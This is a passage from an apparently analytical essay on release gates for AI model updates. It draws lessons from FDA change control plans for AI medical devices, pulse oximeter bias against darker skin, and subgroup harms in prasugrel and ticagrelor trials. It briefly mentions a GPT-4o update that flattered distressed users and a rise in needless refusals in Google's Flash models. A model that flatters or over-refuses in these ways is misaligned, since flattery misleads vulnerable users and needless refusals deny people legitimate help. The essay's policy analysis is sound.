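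Outsiders sometimes examine a failure afterwards. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the Hugging Face incident, according to 日本時事新聞. Such reports can expose weak safeguards, but they come too late to inform the decisions that relied on those safeguards.

Rules that rely on publication are only a partial remedy, because a developer can leave examples of misconduct out of the public version of a report. Its readers may then get a more favourable impression than an evaluator with fuller access. A developer can have good reasons to withhold such examples, particularly if publishing them would help someone evade monitoring, but then somebody outside the company needs to see them.

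OpenAI has begun to allow more access of this kind. In a pilot described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure on-site environment. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It should reduce the problem of self-grading, although being able to find a fault does not in itself give evaluators the power to stop a release.

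Even a strict version of these gates would miss most of the high-stakes domains in which people use chatbots every day. OpenAI tracks a danger under its Preparedness Framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Bad medical advice is generally not new, and a single bad answer falls far short of the thousands of deaths that would count as severe. SB 53's threshold is lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but the harm must come from one incident. If a model's advice contributed to 60 deaths in 60 unrelated conversations, those deaths would probably not count.

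OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The new version moved persuasion out of the framework and left work on the emotional effects of OpenAI's models to other policies. The framework covers incremental updates only if they might reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. An update that flattered distressed users but was no better at making weapons or attacking computers would not have reached any of OpenAI's capability thresholds.

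## How the FDA handles updates to AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale, including software that uses AI to read scans or monitor patients. By June 2026, it had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after release. Makers generally lock their models once the FDA clears or authorises them, so hospitals use the version the FDA reviewed.

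Locking a model also stops it from improving. A maker usually needs to file a new marketing submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining can easily have that effect. Full FDA review of every retraining would make patients wait longer for better versions, but with no review, a device could change until the evidence behind its authorisation no longer applied.

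The FDA handles updates to AI medical devices through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the updates it expects to make and the tests they must pass, which are in effect a release gate. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once the plan is approved, the maker applies the gate to each update and can release any that follow the plan without asking the FDA again.

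### The guidance in force

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in December 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to an approved device needs no further application if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

FDA's first final guidance for AI devices was *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). FDA reissued it on August 18, 2025, and that version is now in force. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), an industry newsletter, reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. One was a footnote in the 2024 text recommending that makers consider a longer list of patient characteristics, including disability and veteran status. Both versions have the same three-part plan, which the 2024 text describes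 in detail.

Related guidance is still changing. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general. In October 2026, FDA prioritised finalising its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also published guidance on change plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

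### The three parts of a plan

The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes and the reason for each. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another type of scanner. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will happen automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All changes must stay within the device's intended use, the medical purpose for which the FDA authorised it.

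The **modification protocol** covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. The maker must choose its measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria before it has a new model to test. It must also keep the test data away from the people and processes that develop the model. The test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data. If the maker plans to reuse a test set, the FDA asks how it will keep developers from learning too much about that set.

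The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original should catch a slow decline, like the rise in needless refusals across Google's Flash models.

In the **impact assessment**, the maker describes the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and how it will reduce the risks. The maker also describes how the changes affect each other and their combined effects. A similar assessment might have helped OpenAI with the combined changes in its April 2025 GPT-4o update.

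The FDA's guidance uses hypothetical devices as examples, three of which show different kinds of acceptance criteria. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

| Invented device | What must improve | Limit on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original |
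| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Sensitivity and specificity | None needed, since both must improve |
| Cancer imaging system | Speed | Sensitivity and specificity must stay above a fixed level |

The monitor has a no-regression rule with a non-inferiority margin, and the cancer system has an absolute floor.

### When an update misses a criterion

The FDA wants each protocol to state that if an update fails a criterion and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker will record it and will not implement the change. The maker may test again if the failure's root cause has nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable if, for example, somebody loaded the wrong scans, but a maker that looks hard enough for outside causes could get several attempts. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, its chance of passing at least one of two independent tests is almost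 10%.

The guidance is not binding, and makers can propose other approaches. An authorised plan, however, becomes part of the device's authorisation. If a maker departs from the plan, the device will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not sell. The FDA can respond by seizing products or seeking an injunction.

A maker can't depart from its plan just because the updated model performs well. In one of FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it would need a new submission. The maker of the intensive-care monitor would also need one if its retrained model could predict a crisis before it began and the maker wanted to advertise this. The new ability may be valuable, but the plan included no method for testing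 it.

### Fibresolve, a real device with a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Doctors need to distinguish this disease from more than 200 other lung diseases, and when scans are inconclusive they may have to consider a surgical biopsy, which can be fatal. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the output as additional information for doctors to use as part of a wider assessment.

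The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve in 2024. Its database lists "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", meaning with a predetermined change control plan, as cleared on November 7, 2025, and the clearance letter confirms that the review covered the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, by the device's developers (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), instead dates the plan to the original authorisation. A later revision of the first plan could explain the difference.

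The update adds a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath) along with the scan. The developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in about 95% of cases. The new version had to score significantly above two fixed minimums and stay within ten percentage points of the old version on both measures.

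| Measure | Floor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed. Both intervals are far above −10, which is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse overall. The evidence that it is better is weaker. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that favourable to version 2 would occur about 5% of the time.

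The sensitivity floor was stricter than it looks, because a version had to find at least 33 of the 83 patients (about 40%) to be significantly above 30% at the usual 5% level. Version 1 had found 34, so the update could find only one fewer and still meet the floor.

The margin was looser. A device whose true sensitivity fell from 41% to just above 31% would count as non-inferior, even though it would miss nearly a quarter of the patients it used to find. The developers based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, 31.0%. This method is questionable because a smaller original study would have had a wider interval and so justified a larger permitted loss. The FDA asks makers for the clinical considerations behind their criteria, and the size of an earlier study is not one. A wide margin may be easier to defend for a device that only supplements a doctor's judgment.

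Testing both versions on the same patients removes differences between patient groups from the comparison, so 300 patients give a more precise comparison than they would if each version had its own group. The developers also kept these patients out of the training data. But they already knew how version 1 had performed on this set, and the cases date from 2005 to 2018. A pass therefore gives less assurance about current patients and scanners than a pass on new data would.

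### Fibresolve's results by subgroup

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the protocol required comparing subgroup results with those of the previous version to confirm non-inferiority before release. Yet they call their published subgroup analyses exploratory and say they should not be used to support claims about particular subgroups. The paper gives no separate non-inferiority margin for any subgroup. Most differences were small compared with their confidence intervals.

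A formal subgroup test would have been difficult. About 86% of the patients were White, which leaves about 43 who were not. If the disease was as common among them as in the whole group, about 12 had it. Detecting one more or one fewer of those cases would change the sensitivity by about eight points, so a ten-point margin would be almost impossible to test.

The weakest result was for patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the predicted value. Both versions detected only 11.8% of those who had the disease. A no-regression rule would pass the update because nothing got worse, but a rule requiring at least 30% detection in every subgroup would have failed both versions. Such a requirement could do harm if it kept the update from everyone else without helping these patients. It would probably be more useful to warn doctors that a negative result means little in early disease.

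Lung-capacity measurements were missing for 29 patients. The software is designed to fall back on version 1 in such cases, so the update can't make these patients' results worse.

### Whether a loss in one subgroup blocks an update

The FDA's guidance has no general rule against an update that performs worse for some subgroup. The FDA asks makers which high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate, and how they will test that better performance in one area, such as sensitivity, doesn't cause "unacceptable" losses in another, such as specificity. The word "unacceptable" implies that some losses are acceptable.

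An individual plan can turn this judgment into a rule. If a plan sets a minimum sensitivity for patients over 75, an update that falls below it can't be released under the plan, however much it helps younger patients. If the plan's criteria measure only overall performance, an update could perform worse for older patients and still meet them all. The maker would still have to keep the device safe and effective for everyone it is meant for, but whether a particular loss breaches that duty is a matter of judgment.

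If an update misses a criterion, the maker can still file a new marketing submission. FDA would then consider the new version's benefits and risks, and might accept a loss in one subgroup for a large enough gain elsewhere. FDA therefore weighs gains against losses when it reviews the plan, and again if the maker files a new submission. Between those reviews, the criteria work as gates, so the maker can't see a bad result and decide alone that it doesn't matter, as AI laboratories can when a model regresses.

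The system is less open to outsiders. FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements, without trade secrets. But an update made under a plan doesn't need a new submission, so FDA doesn't publish a new summary with the update's results. Users should get updated labelling. The subgroup results for Fibresolve's second version are public because its developers published them in a paper.

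FDA also asks makers how they will detect changes in subgroups after release and whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. This monitoring matters because, as *AEGIS* points out, gradual decline is not a reportable event and so does not appear in FDA's adverse event database.

Experience with these plans is also limited. Most makers of AI devices were not using them between 2023 and 2025, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*.

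### What carries over to general-purpose models

AI laboratories could adopt much of this procedure without a regulator. They could set their criteria before testing a candidate, keep a closed test set, compare each model with an older baseline as well as its predecessor, and publish a rule for what happens after a failure. Outside approval is the hardest part to copy voluntarily, because a company can change its own plan whenever it likes if no one else has to approve it.

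Fibresolve's fallback suggests that a developer whose new model is better at coding but worse in crisis conversations could keep sending those conversations to the old model. But Fibresolve's software only has to check whether a measurement is missing. A chatbot system would have to detect a crisis, sometimes from an indirect remark late in a long conversation, and any crisis it missed would go to the new model.

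The main obstacle to applying FDA's approach to general-purpose models is intended use. Fibresolve answers one question about one type of scan, so its maker can list the relevant measures and most of the important subgroups. An intended use can be narrow. In one FDA example, a maker retrains software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays so that it also finds collapsed lungs. The maker needs a new submission, even if the new function is just as accurate. A new general-purpose model changes behaviour in a huge number of uses at once, and its developer can't describe most of those changes in advance, so almost every new model would need a full review under FDA's approach.

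A developer could still define a few high-stakes uses narrowly, such as conversations with adults who mention suicide, and write a plan for each. These plans would cover only known dangers, so they would have missed sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI's release tests did not yet include it. The reference standard would also be weaker, since clinicians disagree about chatbot replies far more often than tissue samples are inconclusive.

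FDA is now considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market yet used it in a regulated way. On August 18, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is not guidance, and that its 26 questions include some about testing a device's competencies and some about agents. FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor.

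One idea in the paper is a master file on a foundation model, a general model that other companies build into their products. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. The FDA would therefore still judge each particular use rather than the model as a whole. But US law treats software as a medical device only if it is intended for a medical purpose, so these rules may not cover a general chatbot that people happen to turn to in a crisis.

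## Pulse oximeters and an average that hid errors in darker skin

A pulse oximeter can meet the FDA's accuracy standard, which combines the errors from everyone in a test into one figure, and still mislead doctors about some of their patients. In hospitals, researchers have repeatedly found that oximeters miss dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients.

### How FDA measures accuracy

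An oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It shines light of different wavelengths through the skin and calculates the percentage by comparing how much of each the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can distort the estimate. Drawing blood from an artery gives a more reliable figure but is slower and more invasive.

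To test an oximeter, a laboratory gradually lowers the oxygen that healthy volunteers breathe and takes samples of their arterial blood. It then compares the oximeter's reading (SpO₂) with the saturation measured in the blood (SaO₂). For $n$ pairs of readings, the standard accuracy figure is the root-mean-square error:

$$A_{rms} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{SpO}_{2,i}-\text{SaO}_{2,i}\right)^2}$$

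A lower A_rms is better. According to the FDA, an A_rms of 3% generally means that about 66% of readings were within 3 percentage points of the blood measurement and about 95% were within 6.

Squaring the errors removes their direction. If the true saturation is 90%, a reading of 94% counts as much as a reading of 86%, although the high reading is usually more dangerous because it can hide a need for oxygen. The square of A_rms equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors, so the same A_rms can come from random errors in both directions or from a device that consistently reads too high.

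### The 2013 rules

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), the guidance still in force, recommends testing at least 10 healthy people and collecting at least 200 pairs of readings. At least two people or 15% of the group, whichever is larger, should be "darkly pigmented", a term the guidance does not define. The typical limit on A_rms is 3% for sensors that shine light through a finger and 3.5% for ear clips and sensors that use reflected light.

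These limits apply to all the readings together. In the invented test below, ten volunteers each provide 20 pairs of readings.

| Volunteers | Mean error | Standard deviation | A_rms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with lighter skin | 0 | 2 points | 2.0% |
| 2 with darker skin | +4 points | 2 points | 4.5% |
| All 10 | +0.8 points | 2.6 points | 2.7% |

The pooled figure is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 2.0^2 + 0.2 \times 4.47^2} = 2.7$, so the device passes a 3% limit, although it would clearly fail if tested on the darker-skinned volunteers alone. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 87% and a hospital investigates readings below 92%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the device would miss the low saturation in about 31% of readings from patients with darker skin and 0.6% from patients with lighter skin.

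A separate limit for darker skin would have been hard to enforce with only two people. Readings from the same person tend to share that person's error, so taking more helps only a little. If people's average errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average for two people is uncertain by about two points either way. The FDA also asked for plots of each volunteer's errors, which might have alerted a reviewer to a problem, but the guidance set no limit for any skin-tone group.

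The problem was already known. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, describes research from 2005 in which some oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation in healthy volunteers with dark skin. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, a summary of a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and others, dates the first reports to nearly 40 years ago.

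### Low oxygen that the oximeter missed

Sjoding and colleagues brought the issue to wide attention with *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). They used records from about 10,000 patients, some treated at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020 and others in intensive care at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They paired oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes and looked for occult hypoxemia, or hidden low oxygen, which they defined as a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92–96%.

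At Michigan, blood tests found low oxygen in about 12% of such readings from Black patients and about 4% of those from White patients. In the larger group of hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%. An oximeter reading that looked acceptable was nearly three times as likely to be dangerously wrong for a Black patient as for a White patient.

*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled devices from several manufacturers. The objection is fair and limits what the study can establish about any particular oximeter model, since a few bad devices could account for much of the difference. Race is also only a rough proxy for skin tone. But neither objection offers much reassurance to a patient whose hospital doesn't know how its own oximeter performs on darker skin.

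Later research found the same pattern in other settings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2019, found more hidden low oxygen in Black patients outside intensive care, and their readings were more biased and less precise. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study by Burnett and colleagues of about 151,000 readings taken during surgery. The mean error was −0.2 points for White patients and +0.6 for Black patients, a gap of less than one point, but the standard deviations were 6.3 and 9.1 points. Even the smaller standard deviation is about twice the error that the FDA allows in tests on healthy volunteers.

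The problem may also affect the diagnosis of sleep apnea. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on research at Mass General Brigham in which scoring based on oxygen levels identified about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in White ones. The researchers defined the events by airflow, which does not depend on an oximeter.

### Delayed treatment for COVID-19

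In *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023) linked these errors to delayed care. They studied 24,504 COVID-19 patients at 186 US hospitals, where doctors used a saturation below 94% to decide who should get remdesivir or dexamethasone. They counted a patient as having an unrecognised need for treatment if the blood test showed a saturation below 94% but the oximeter showed 94% or higher.

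Among 8,635 patients whose oximeter readings on admission did not indicate a need for treatment, Black patients had 46% higher odds of an unrecognised need than White patients. Patients with an unrecognised need received treatment after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours when the oximeter had also shown the need. They also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, but were not significantly more likely to die.

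The delay did not differ significantly by race. These errors seem to slow treatment for patients of any race, but Black patients had more of them. The study may understate the harm because it could include only patients who had an arterial blood test, and a patient with a falsely reassuring reading may never get one.

The evidence that these errors cause harm is weaker than the evidence that they occur. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that low blood oxygen missed by oximeters is probably more common in Black patients, but found too few comparable studies to conclude firmly whether its clinical effects differ by race.

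### The draft guidance of January 2025

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) would require a much larger test, with at least 150 healthy participants and 3,000 pairs of readings. In one of two skin-tone assessments, staff would compare each participant's forehead with the ten colours of the Monk Skin Tone scale and put the participant in one of three groups (tones 1–4, 5–7 or 8–10). Each group would have to make up at least a quarter of the participants.

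Second, they would use an instrument to measure skin colour, including where the sensor touches the skin, and calculate the Individual Typology Angle:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

Here $L^*$ is lightness and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow. Darker skin has a lower angle. FDA's colour values for the Monk scale give an angle of about 50° for tone 5 and about −55° for tone 8.

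An oximeter would have to meet three criteria, all with statistical significance:

- A_rms for all participants together is below 3%.
- The largest difference in mean error between any two Monk groups is less than 3.5 points when true saturation is 70–85%, and less than 1.5 points when it is higher.
- The same limits apply to the difference in mean error associated with a 100-point change in ITA.

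The device in the invented test would probably fail the second criterion, because its mean errors differed by four points. Under the draft, makers would also publish the mean error for each Monk group in the labelling of prescription oximeters.

However, the draft has no separate A_rms limit for any group, and its new limits cover only mean errors. Suppose an oximeter has no mean error in any group, but its errors have a standard deviation of two points in the two lighter groups and four in the darkest, which makes up a quarter of the readings. The pooled A_rms is about 2.6%, so the device could meet all three criteria. With the same 92% cut-off, it would miss a true saturation of 87% in about 11% of readings from the darkest group and 0.6% of readings from the other two. This is a practical weakness because the veterans' study and Burnett and colleagues both found less precise readings in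 Black patients.

After adjusting for other factors, Fawzy and colleagues found that oximeters overestimated saturation by 0.93 points more in Black patients than in White patients. That difference is below the draft's 1.5-point limit, but in the same hospitals Black patients had 46% higher odds of an unrecognised need for treatment. The comparison with the draft limit is imperfect because the patients were ill and the study compared racial groups across many devices, but it suggests that 1.5 points may not be a safe margin.

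### Objections and delay

Manufacturers mostly objected to the size and cost of the test. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that the trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA called the figure of 150 participants arbitrary, and that MDMA contrasted it with the 24 in a planned update to the international standard. Both groups warned that laboratories lacked the capacity for such large studies and that this could cause shortages, especially of devices for newborns. Medtronic, which makes oximeters, wanted FDA to wait for the updated standard. AdvaMed added that some makers might avoid FDA review by selling home oximeters as wellness products.

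The number of participants a test needs depends on how much average error varies from person to person. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and 24 people in three equal groups, the difference between two groups would be uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so even a device with no measured difference would barely meet the limit. With 150 people, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.6 points. But if the standard deviation were only 0.7 points, 24 people could be enough for a good device. MDMA's complaint that FDA had based its number on a borderline device therefore had some merit. FDA's draft suggests adjusting the sample size during a study when the variation is uncertain, but it still recommends at least 150 people.

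The American Medical Association wanted explicit accuracy standards and warning labels on oximeters known to perform worse on some skin tones. Lipnick and his co-authors called FDA's draft a great step forward but warned of unintended harm if the agency did not refine it. The advocacy group Public Citizen considered the draft an improvement, citing the larger number of participants and the wider range of skin tones.

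FDA had not finalised the draft by early December 2026, so the 2013 rules still applied. FDA's plans for fiscal year 2026 listed the guidance as "under construction", below both priority lists. Taylor reports that FDA has since made finalising it a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, which means it will publish the guidance if resources permit.

### A floor for each group or a limit on differences

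To protect patients with darker skin, FDA could have set an absolute limit on error for each group, such as an A_rms below 3% in every Monk group. It chose instead to limit the differences between groups. A device can pass one of these rules and fail the other.

Suppose a maker improves an oximeter. A quarter of the readings come from people with darker skin, the errors in each group have a standard deviation of two points, and all true saturations are above 85%.

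| | Old device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, lighter skin | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |
| Mean error, darker skin | +2.5 points | +1.9 points |
| A_rms, lighter skin | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| A_rms, darker skin | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Pooled A_rms below 3% | Passes (2.7%) | Passes (2.2%) |
| A_rms below 3% in each group | Fails | Passes |
| Difference in mean error below 1.5 points | Passes (1.0) | Fails (1.8) |

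The new device is more accurate for everyone, but it fails the limit on differences because it improved more for people with lighter skin. A maker could get it to pass by making it read half a point higher for people with lighter skin, which would make it less accurate for them without helping anyone with darker skin. The difference would then fall to 1.3 points, and the pooled A_rms would still be only about 2.3%.

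The maker could still argue for clearance on other grounds. But if the FDA held to its criteria, patients could be left with the old device, which can generally stay on sale.

Differences between groups still matter because hospitals usually apply the same cut-off to everyone. If an oximeter reads two points too high for all patients, a hospital can raise its cut-off by two points. But no single cut-off works when the oximeter reads too high only for patients with darker skin, because raising it to protect them would lead the hospital to treat some other patients unnecessarily. A limit on differences also prevents a maker from meeting a lenient floor and then improving the device only for the majority.

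Requiring a replacement device to meet a minimum standard in each group, and to perform no worse than the old device in any group, would avoid the perverse result. The new oximeter in the example would meet both requirements. Its label could state the remaining 1.8-point difference, so that doctors could order a blood test sooner when a patient with darker skin has a borderline reading.

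## Prasugrel, ticagrelor and harm to a subgroup in a successful drug trial

A hospital needs an oximeter that works on everyone, but it can give different patients different drugs. A regulator can therefore approve a drug for most patients and tell doctors not to give it to a group that it harms. The FDA considered this option for prasugrel and ticagrelor, two drugs that prevent blood clots. In large trials, each did better overall than clopidogrel, the established drug, but seemed to do worse in one subgroup. The FDA excluded prasugrel's subgroup, people who had previously had a stroke, but approved ticagrelor for its subgroup, patients in the United States.

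All three drugs stop blood platelets from clumping together. Doctors prescribe them with aspirin for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks and unstable angina (chest pain caused by a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart). A stronger drug prevents more clots but usually causes more bleeding, so it can leave a patient worse off even if it works as intended.

### Prasugrel after a stroke

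Wiviott, Braunwald and colleagues (2007) reported the results of the TRITON-TIMI 38 trial in *Prasugrel versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes*. The investigators randomly assigned prasugrel or clopidogrel to 13,608 patients due to have a procedure on their heart arteries, and counted deaths from cardiovascular causes, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal strokes. According to the review *Overcoming limitations of current antiplatelet drugs*, 643 patients on prasugrel (9.9%) and 781 on clopidogrel (12.1%) had one of these events over a mean of 14.5 months. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of events on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one, was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.90).

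Major bleeding rose from 1.8% with clopidogrel to 2.4% with prasugrel, and life-threatening bleeding rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. According to NEJM Clinician, prasugrel prevented 23 heart attacks and caused 6 major haemorrhages for every 1,000 patients who took it instead of clopidogrel.

But patients who had previously had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief blockage that causes stroke-like symptoms, did worse on prasugrel when the investigators counted major bleeding together with deaths, heart attacks and strokes. *Antithrombotic Therapy for Percutaneous Cardiovascular Interventions*, another review, gives a hazard ratio of 1.54, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 2.32. RxFiles' *TRITON TIMI 38 Trial Summary* reports one additional bad outcome for every 15 patients treated. Together, these figures imply about 90 bad outcomes among roughly 500 patients, who made up about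 4% of the trial.

The FDA label for prasugrel gives the stroke rates:

| Earlier stroke or TIA | Strokes on prasugrel | Strokes on clopidogrel |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| No | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the first row describes 4% of the patients, the stroke rates for the whole trial are about 1.1% and 1.0%. The fivefold increase in the subgroup barely changes the overall rate, much like the increase in crisis failures in the hypothetical model update.

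The FDA approved prasugrel but contraindicated it for anyone with a history of stroke or TIA, meaning that they should not be given the drug. It repeated this instruction in a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The case for excluding these patients was strong because the harm was often irreversible, doctors could ask about earlier strokes, and the patients could still take clopidogrel. Rejecting the drug would have denied its benefit to the other 96%.

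Two other groups, people aged 75 or over and people weighing less than 60 kg, had no net benefit, but the evidence of harm was weaker. The label generally advises against prasugrel for people aged 75 or over, but doesn't ban it outright as it does for people who have had a stroke.

### Ticagrelor in the United States

The PLATO trial compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel in 18,624 patients in 43 countries. *A new paradigm shift in antithrombotic therapy* reports that 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% of those on clopidogrel died from vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke within 12 months. The hazard ratio was 0.84 (0.77 to 0.92). Ticagrelor also reduced deaths from any cause from 5.9% to 4.5%, a surprisingly large benefit. It did not increase total major bleeding. However, *Antiplatelet and Antithrombin Strategies in Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports that major bleeding unrelated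 to bypass surgery rose from 3.8% to 4.5% and that more patients had fatal bleeds inside the skull.

In the United States, by contrast, the event rate was higher on ticagrelor (11.9%) than on clopidogrel (9.5%), a hazard ratio of 1.27. The confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 1.75, so the US data alone were compatible with anything from a small benefit to serious harm.

AstraZeneca, which makes ticagrelor, blamed aspirin. *The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program*, a review of the ticagrelor trials, reports that 53.6% of US patients took at least 300 mg of aspirin a day, compared with 1.7% elsewhere. Among US patients on these high doses, the hazard ratio was 1.62 (0.99 to 2.64). Among those on 100 mg or less, it was 0.73 (0.40 to 1.33). Patients in other countries also seemed to benefit more from ticagrelor if they took less aspirin.

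Doshi (2024), in *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, describes the dispute that followed inside the FDA. In 2010, the agency's outside advisers voted 7–1 for approval but urged it to require a new US trial afterwards. The FDA had the legal power to do this, but instead asked AstraZeneca to apply again with a fuller analysis of the aspirin explanation.

Thomas Marciniak, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the new application, rejected the explanation and recommended against approval. He had found so many problems with the trial's data that he thought the US results showed, at best, the drug's true effect. His superiors disagreed. A senior official reasoned that the FDA should approve ticagrelor whether the US result was due to chance or to aspirin, and the agency approved it in July 2011. The label has a boxed warning against taking ticagrelor with more than 100 mg of aspirin a day.

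The official's reasoning is sound if the reversal was due to chance or aspirin. If it was chance, the overall result applies to Americans too, and if it was aspirin, doctors can lower the dose. Keeping the drug from Americans would not help them in either case. But the argument leaves out two other possibilities, which a US trial could have tested. Something else about US patients or their care may have caused the reversal, or the data from other countries may have been less reliable.

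### How often chance reverses a subgroup

Regulators distrust a single subgroup result because even an effective drug will often look useless or harmful in some part of a trial. The best-known example is ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, explains that aspirin clearly saved lives, with 804 vascular deaths among 8,587 patients who took it for a month and 1,016 among 8,600 who did not. When the investigators divided the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared not to work for those born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths among patients who took it and 147 among those who did not. For Capricorns, it seemed to halve deaths.

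It is fairly easy to calculate how often this should happen. Suppose a trial has $k$ subgroups of equal size that don't overlap, the drug has the same true effect in each, and the estimates follow a bell curve. Let $Z$ be the true effect divided by the standard error of the estimate for the whole trial. Each subgroup has only $1/k$ of the patients, so its standard error is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large. The probability that at least one subgroup points the wrong way is then

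$$P = 1-\left[\Phi\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\right]^k$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

A trial with a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual 5% significance level has a $Z$ of about 3.24. If PLATO and ISIS-2 measured the true effects exactly, their $Z$ values would be about 3.84 and 5.23.

| Equal subgroups | Trial with 90% power | Effect as strong as in PLATO | Effect as strong as in ISIS-2 |
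|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1% | Below 0.1% |
| 4 | 19% | 11% | 1% to 2% |
| 6 | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| 12 | 90% | 82% | 56% |

With twelve star signs, then, a reversal in at least one was more likely than not, even in a trial with overwhelming evidence that aspirin worked. A good AI model that must pass a long list of release gates could similarly be blocked by chance.

These figures include any estimate on the wrong side of zero, however small. A statistically significant reversal is much rarer: the trial with 90% power and twelve subgroups would have only about a 2% chance of producing one. The harm from prasugrel in patients with a previous stroke was only just significant, while the harm from ticagrelor in US patients was not significant.

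Real subgroups also differ in size. If ticagrelor worked equally well everywhere, the width of the US confidence interval in PLATO implies about a 14% chance of a US hazard ratio above 1, and only about a 0.6% chance of one of 1.27 or higher. That makes luck look unlikely, but people would also have noticed a reversal elsewhere, so the relevant probability is somewhat higher than 0.6%.

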